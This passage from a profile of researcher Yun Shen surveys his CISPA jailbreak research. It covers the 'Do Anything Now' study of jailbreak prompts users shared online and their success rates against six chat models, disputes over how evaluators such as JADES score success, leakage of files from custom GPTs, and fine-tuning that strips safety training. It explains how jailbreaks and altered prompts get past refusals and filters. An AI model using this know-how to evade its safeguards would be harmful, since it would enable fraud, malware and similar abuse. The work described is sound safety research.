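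Shen has 31 works with Zhang on dblp's list, which runs to 2025. He is first author on two of them, MNEMON and the model stealing paper, which has a note saying that he and Xinlei He of CISPA contributed equally. Doctoral students at CISPA led many of the others. Shen is next to last on 15 of the 31, though in 2025 he was more often second or third. Zhang is last on all of them except MNEMON, where Stringhini is last.

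In this field, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the next-to-last author is often a senior adviser. That role would fit an experienced industry researcher working with students. But author order doesn't show how much time Shen spent on a paper or whether he agrees with every sentence in it.

In 2022 the collaborators also began studying backdoors, the hidden rules tested in Cerberus. This work appeared in 2023 at NDSS, in 2024 at USENIX Security and in the Findings of NAACL, a language-processing conference, and in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

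## How well language-model safeguards hold: from "Do Anything Now" to JADES

Shen's work with CISPA turned to language models in 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. Companies train these models to refuse certain requests, and users were already trading jailbreak prompts. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected such prompts from the places where users posted them and measured how well they worked. The first author is Xinyue Shen of CISPA, and Yun Shen, then at NetApp, is fourth of five. The team posted a first version in August 2023, later extended the data to December, and published the study at CCS in 2024. Its results are about 2023 models, which are now long out of date.

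### Who shared jailbreak prompts

The researchers collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. They counted 1,405 as jailbreak prompts, mostly because users had tagged them that way. As a check, three people separately labelled a random sample of 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 ordinary ones. Their agreement was 0.925, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. So people can tell the two kinds apart, but the figure doesn't show how often the users' tags were right.

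Most people who shared jailbreak prompts were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted one, 632 did so only once. Another 28 posted them over more than 100 days, and the most active of these posted 36 prompts over 250 days. Prompt-sharing websites overtook Reddit and Discord in September 2023 and supplied at least three-quarters of jailbreak prompts from then on.

The study also reports 131 "communities", which are clusters of similar prompts. The researchers compared every pair of prompts by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, linked the similar pairs, and used a program to find the clusters. Shen had once linked similar emails in much the same way to find phishing campaigns. About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted 42 days on average, compared with 208 days for the larger ones.

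### Testing six models

For the test, the researchers took five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters. They combined each prompt with 390 questions that broke OpenAI's usage rules, 30 for each of 13 forbidden scenarios such as fraud and hate speech. GPT-4 wrote the questions and the researchers reviewed them. Each model received every combination five times, so its 107,250 attempts came from only 55 prompts and 390 questions.

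The six models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, and three that anyone could download: ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna. The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator judges to have produced the forbidden content. The table gives some results for GPT-3.5.

| Scenario | Question alone | With a jailbreak prompt (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% |
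| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% |
| Legal opinion | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| All 13 scenarios | 41.0% | 68.5% |

The overall average of 68.5% is a poor guide to the prompts' effect, because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak. OpenAI's rules covered legal advice and political campaigning as well as crime, and GPT-3.5 mostly answered questions on those subjects anyway. The effect is clearer in the six scenarios where GPT-3.5 normally refused: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and privacy violations. The prompts raised the average success rate in those scenarios from 9% to 60%.

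Five jailbreak prompts did far better than average, succeeding more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of these had been online for over 240 days. Dolly answered 85.7% of the questions even without a jailbreak.

Xinyue Shen and colleagues also tested three external filters, which check requests or answers separately from the model. OpenAI's filter lowered the average success rate on GPT-3.5 by 9.1 percentage points, OpenChatKit's by 3.0 and Nvidia's NeMo-Guardrails by 1.9. OpenAI's filter lowered the success rate of the most effective prompt by 43.1 points, but more than half of the attempts with that prompt still succeeded.

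Changes to the model itself made more difference. The same prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 10.3% on the November version. The November version refused even to add 1 and 1 when one of the blocked prompts was attached, so OpenAI had probably found a way to recognise the prompts and not only the harmful questions. The protection was fragile, though, as altering the best prompt raised its success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%.

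### The case for publishing

The researchers acknowledge that showing how a model can produce harmful content may help people misuse it, but they argue that companies and other researchers need to know about the problem to build stronger safeguards. They also describe the prompts as publicly accessible and ready to use, which makes them more dangerous but means the study did not create the danger.

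They reported their findings to OpenAI, ZhipuAI (which makes ChatGLM), Databricks (Dolly), LMSYS (Vicuna) and the prompt-sharing website FlowGPT. Only LMSYS had acknowledged the report when they submitted the paper, though they also say that FlowGPT's security team was investigating. They do not list Google, whose PaLM 2 they tested, among the recipients.

The argument that the prompts were already public is weaker for those from Discord, where some users, hoping to avoid detection, had asked others not to repost them. The researchers released their whole collection. A single file of 1,405 jailbreak prompts is easier to use than scattered posts, both for attackers and for companies that want to test their models. Success rates fell that November, which suggests that companies can act against known prompts, though no evidence links the fall to this study.

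### What counts as success

All of these rates depend on how the researchers decided that an attempt had worked. They had too many answers to read, so they used ChatGLM, one of the six models under test, to label whether each one answered the question. Given 15 worked examples, ChatGLM matched the researchers' labels on 89.8% of a sample of 400.

Two years later, Yun Shen, Backes and Zhang, with Chu and five others, criticised this way of judging in the JADES paper, first posted in August 2025 and published in 2026 at EMNLP, a language-processing conference. They include "Do Anything Now" among the studies that ask a model for one overall verdict. They argue that such a judge is easy to mislead, for example with a confident list of numbered steps that contains nothing useful. They count a jailbreak as successful only if the answer would help the attacker do what he or she asked about.

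JADES therefore marks an answer part by part, much as a teacher marks an exam. One language model splits the harmful question into at most five parts and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Other models remove irrelevant sentences from the answer, match what remains to the parts, and score each part 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The total is the weighted sum of these scores. A total of 0.25 or less is a failure, 0.75 or more is a full success, and anything in between is a partial success.

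Suppose someone asks how to get into a music festival without a ticket:

| Part of the question | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to get in | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| How to avoid the staff | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| What to do about a wristband | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.275 |

This answer barely counts as a partial success. If the judge had scored the second part 0.25, the total would have been 0.2, which is a failure.

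To test JADES, three people labelled each of 400 answers to harmful questions. By majority vote, 145 were failures, 138 partial successes and 117 full successes. When Chu and colleagues counted partial successes as successes, JADES agreed with the human labels 98.5% of the time. None of five older evaluators reached 89%. Three of them counted too many failures as successes, including the one from *JailbreakRadar*, an earlier CISPA study by Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025).

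Chu and colleagues then used JADES to re-score five known attacks and concluded that earlier work had overestimated the success of nearly all of them. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 93% to 69% on GPT-3.5 and from 90% to 49% on Llama 2, but only from 78% to 72% on GPT-4. *How Real is Your Jailbreak* (2026), which proposes a different evaluator, also reports that existing evaluators tend to overestimate success.

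The further claim that most of the remaining successes are only partial is less certain. In the benchmark of 400 answers, JADES marked down to partial 48 of the 117 that people had rated as full successes. People rated 46% of the successes as full, while JADES rated only 28% as full. Some of the apparent weakness of jailbreaks therefore comes from JADES's strict marking.

### Two later tests of JADES

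Two papers from September 2026 tested JADES on the same benchmark and got lower figures. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six evaluators and ranked JADES first, with 92.3% agreement. JADES also ranked first, with 95.2%, on a second set of 330 answers from *JailMeter*, a paper by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, who built a rival evaluator. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, excluded partial successes, leaving 262 clear-cut answers. JADES agreed with people on 81.3% of these, compared with 92.0% for the older StrongREJECT.

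| Test | Model doing the judging | Answers | JADES's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | GPT-4o | all 400 | 98.5% |
| Chu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 262 clear-cut | 99.2% (from their counts) |
| Mu | Qwen, altered not to refuse | all 400 | 92.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 262 clear-cut | 81.3% |

The most likely reason for the differences is the language model inside JADES. With GPT-4o, JADES recognised all 117 full successes as at least partial, but with Gemini it missed 35% of them. Chu and colleagues also found that results varied when they swapped models. By their agreement scores, DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict as GPT-4o on about 93% of answers, but GPT-4.1 did so on only about 61%, because it often refused to handle the harmful material. Mu also ran the judge at a setting that adds randomness, which Chu and colleagues kept to a minimum. One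 slightly different score can change the verdict, as in the festival example.

Mu reports a false alarm rate of 5.8% and an F1 score, which combines false alarms with missed successes, of 92.5%. These figures and the reported accuracy are consistent only if about 190 of the 400 answers were failures, but Chu and colleagues counted 145. Mu may have used a different version of the labels or made a mistake. Either way, 92.3% and 98.5% are not strictly comparable.

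Mu is the paper's only author and is listed as an "Independent Researcher". However, 14 of the paper's 70 references share at least one author with JADES, and some of those are on unrelated subjects, such as web pages written to attract AI search tools. This could simply reflect how much the CISPA group publishes, and nothing in the paper shows a connection to the group. Wu and colleagues work at the University of Illinois and the bank Capital One, so they are more clearly separate from it, but they were promoting a rival evaluator.

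Wu and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that an answer can look helpful but be wrong. They collected 154 answers from models that had chosen to give false information instead of refusing. JADES counted 79.2% of these as successful jailbreaks, and 81.8% with its optional fact-checker. Chu and colleagues had found that the fact-checker raised accuracy from 85% to 97% on a different set of questions. Wu and colleagues' own evaluator still counted 42.2% of the 154 answers as successful. Nobody checked that each answer was false, so some of these verdicts may have been right.

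Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Wu and colleagues accept that a model should refuse some requests, such as how to make a chemical weapon, so even a wrong answer means the safeguard failed. A company checking its safeguards may want to count every answer that isn't a refusal, while someone estimating the harm needs to know whether the instructions would work. JADES is built for estimating harm, so its lower success rates don't mean models refused more often.

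### What this means for the 2023 figures

None of these researchers re-scored the answers from "Do Anything Now". The closest evidence is Chu and colleagues' test of prompts from JailbreakChat, one of the 14 sources used in "Do Anything Now". On Vicuna, the success rate was 90% under an older evaluator but 63% under JADES, and only 5% of attempts were full successes. If success means usable instructions, the 2023 rates are probably too high as well.

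Researchers can correct some of this if they know the judge's error rate. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge*, recommends testing the judge on human-labelled answers and adjusting the success rate for the judge's precision, the share of its "successes" that people confirm. ChatGLM's precision was 90.9%, which would lower the 68.5% average for GPT-3.5 to about 62%. It also missed 7.6% of the real successes, and allowing for those brings the figure back up to 67%. But the people who labelled the sample, like ChatGLM, were judging whether the response answered the question, so this correction can't show how many answers would have been useful in practice.

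The study's comparisons are more reliable than its absolute rates, because the same judge scored the answers with and without jailbreak prompts. The judge may have favored jailbroken answers, which are longer and more confusing than refusals. But if the 60% success rate in the six normally refused scenarios fell by the same proportion as the Vicuna result did, it would still be 42%, compared with 9% for the questions alone.

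The two papers therefore differ more in emphasis than in substance. Xinyue Shen and colleagues conclude that no single measure can stop every jailbreak and recommend combining several. Chu and colleagues say the threat is real but less severe than earlier evaluations suggested. Yun Shen reached both conclusions jointly with co-authors.

### Custom GPTs and safety training

Shen also worked on the risks of GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose and can share with others. *GPTracker*, which CISPA lists at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, measures harmful use of GPTs on a large scale. *When GPT Spills the Tea* examines leaks of the files that builders upload for their GPTs to consult. According to the abstract in the ACL Anthology, the researchers analyzed metadata on 651,022 GPTs, along with 11,820 data flows and 1,466 responses, and found five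 ways in which information about the files could leak. When a GPT's code-running tool was switched on, outsiders could download the original files about 96% of the time. Of the leaked files, 28.8% were under copyright, including digital copies from major publishers and a listed company's internal documents.

*The Art of (Mis)alignment*, published in the Findings of ACL 2026, examines an attack that needs no jailbreak prompt. Anyone who can download a model can train it further, so an attacker can remove its safety training and publish the altered version. The researchers tried six training methods on four models, first to remove the safety training and then to restore it. ORPO was the most effective at removing it and DPO at restoring it. Both methods teach a model from pairs of better and worse answers. DPO also made the models less useful, and repeated rounds of removal and repair left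 lasting effects, so a company that retrains a model of unknown origin can't assume the model is back to its original state.
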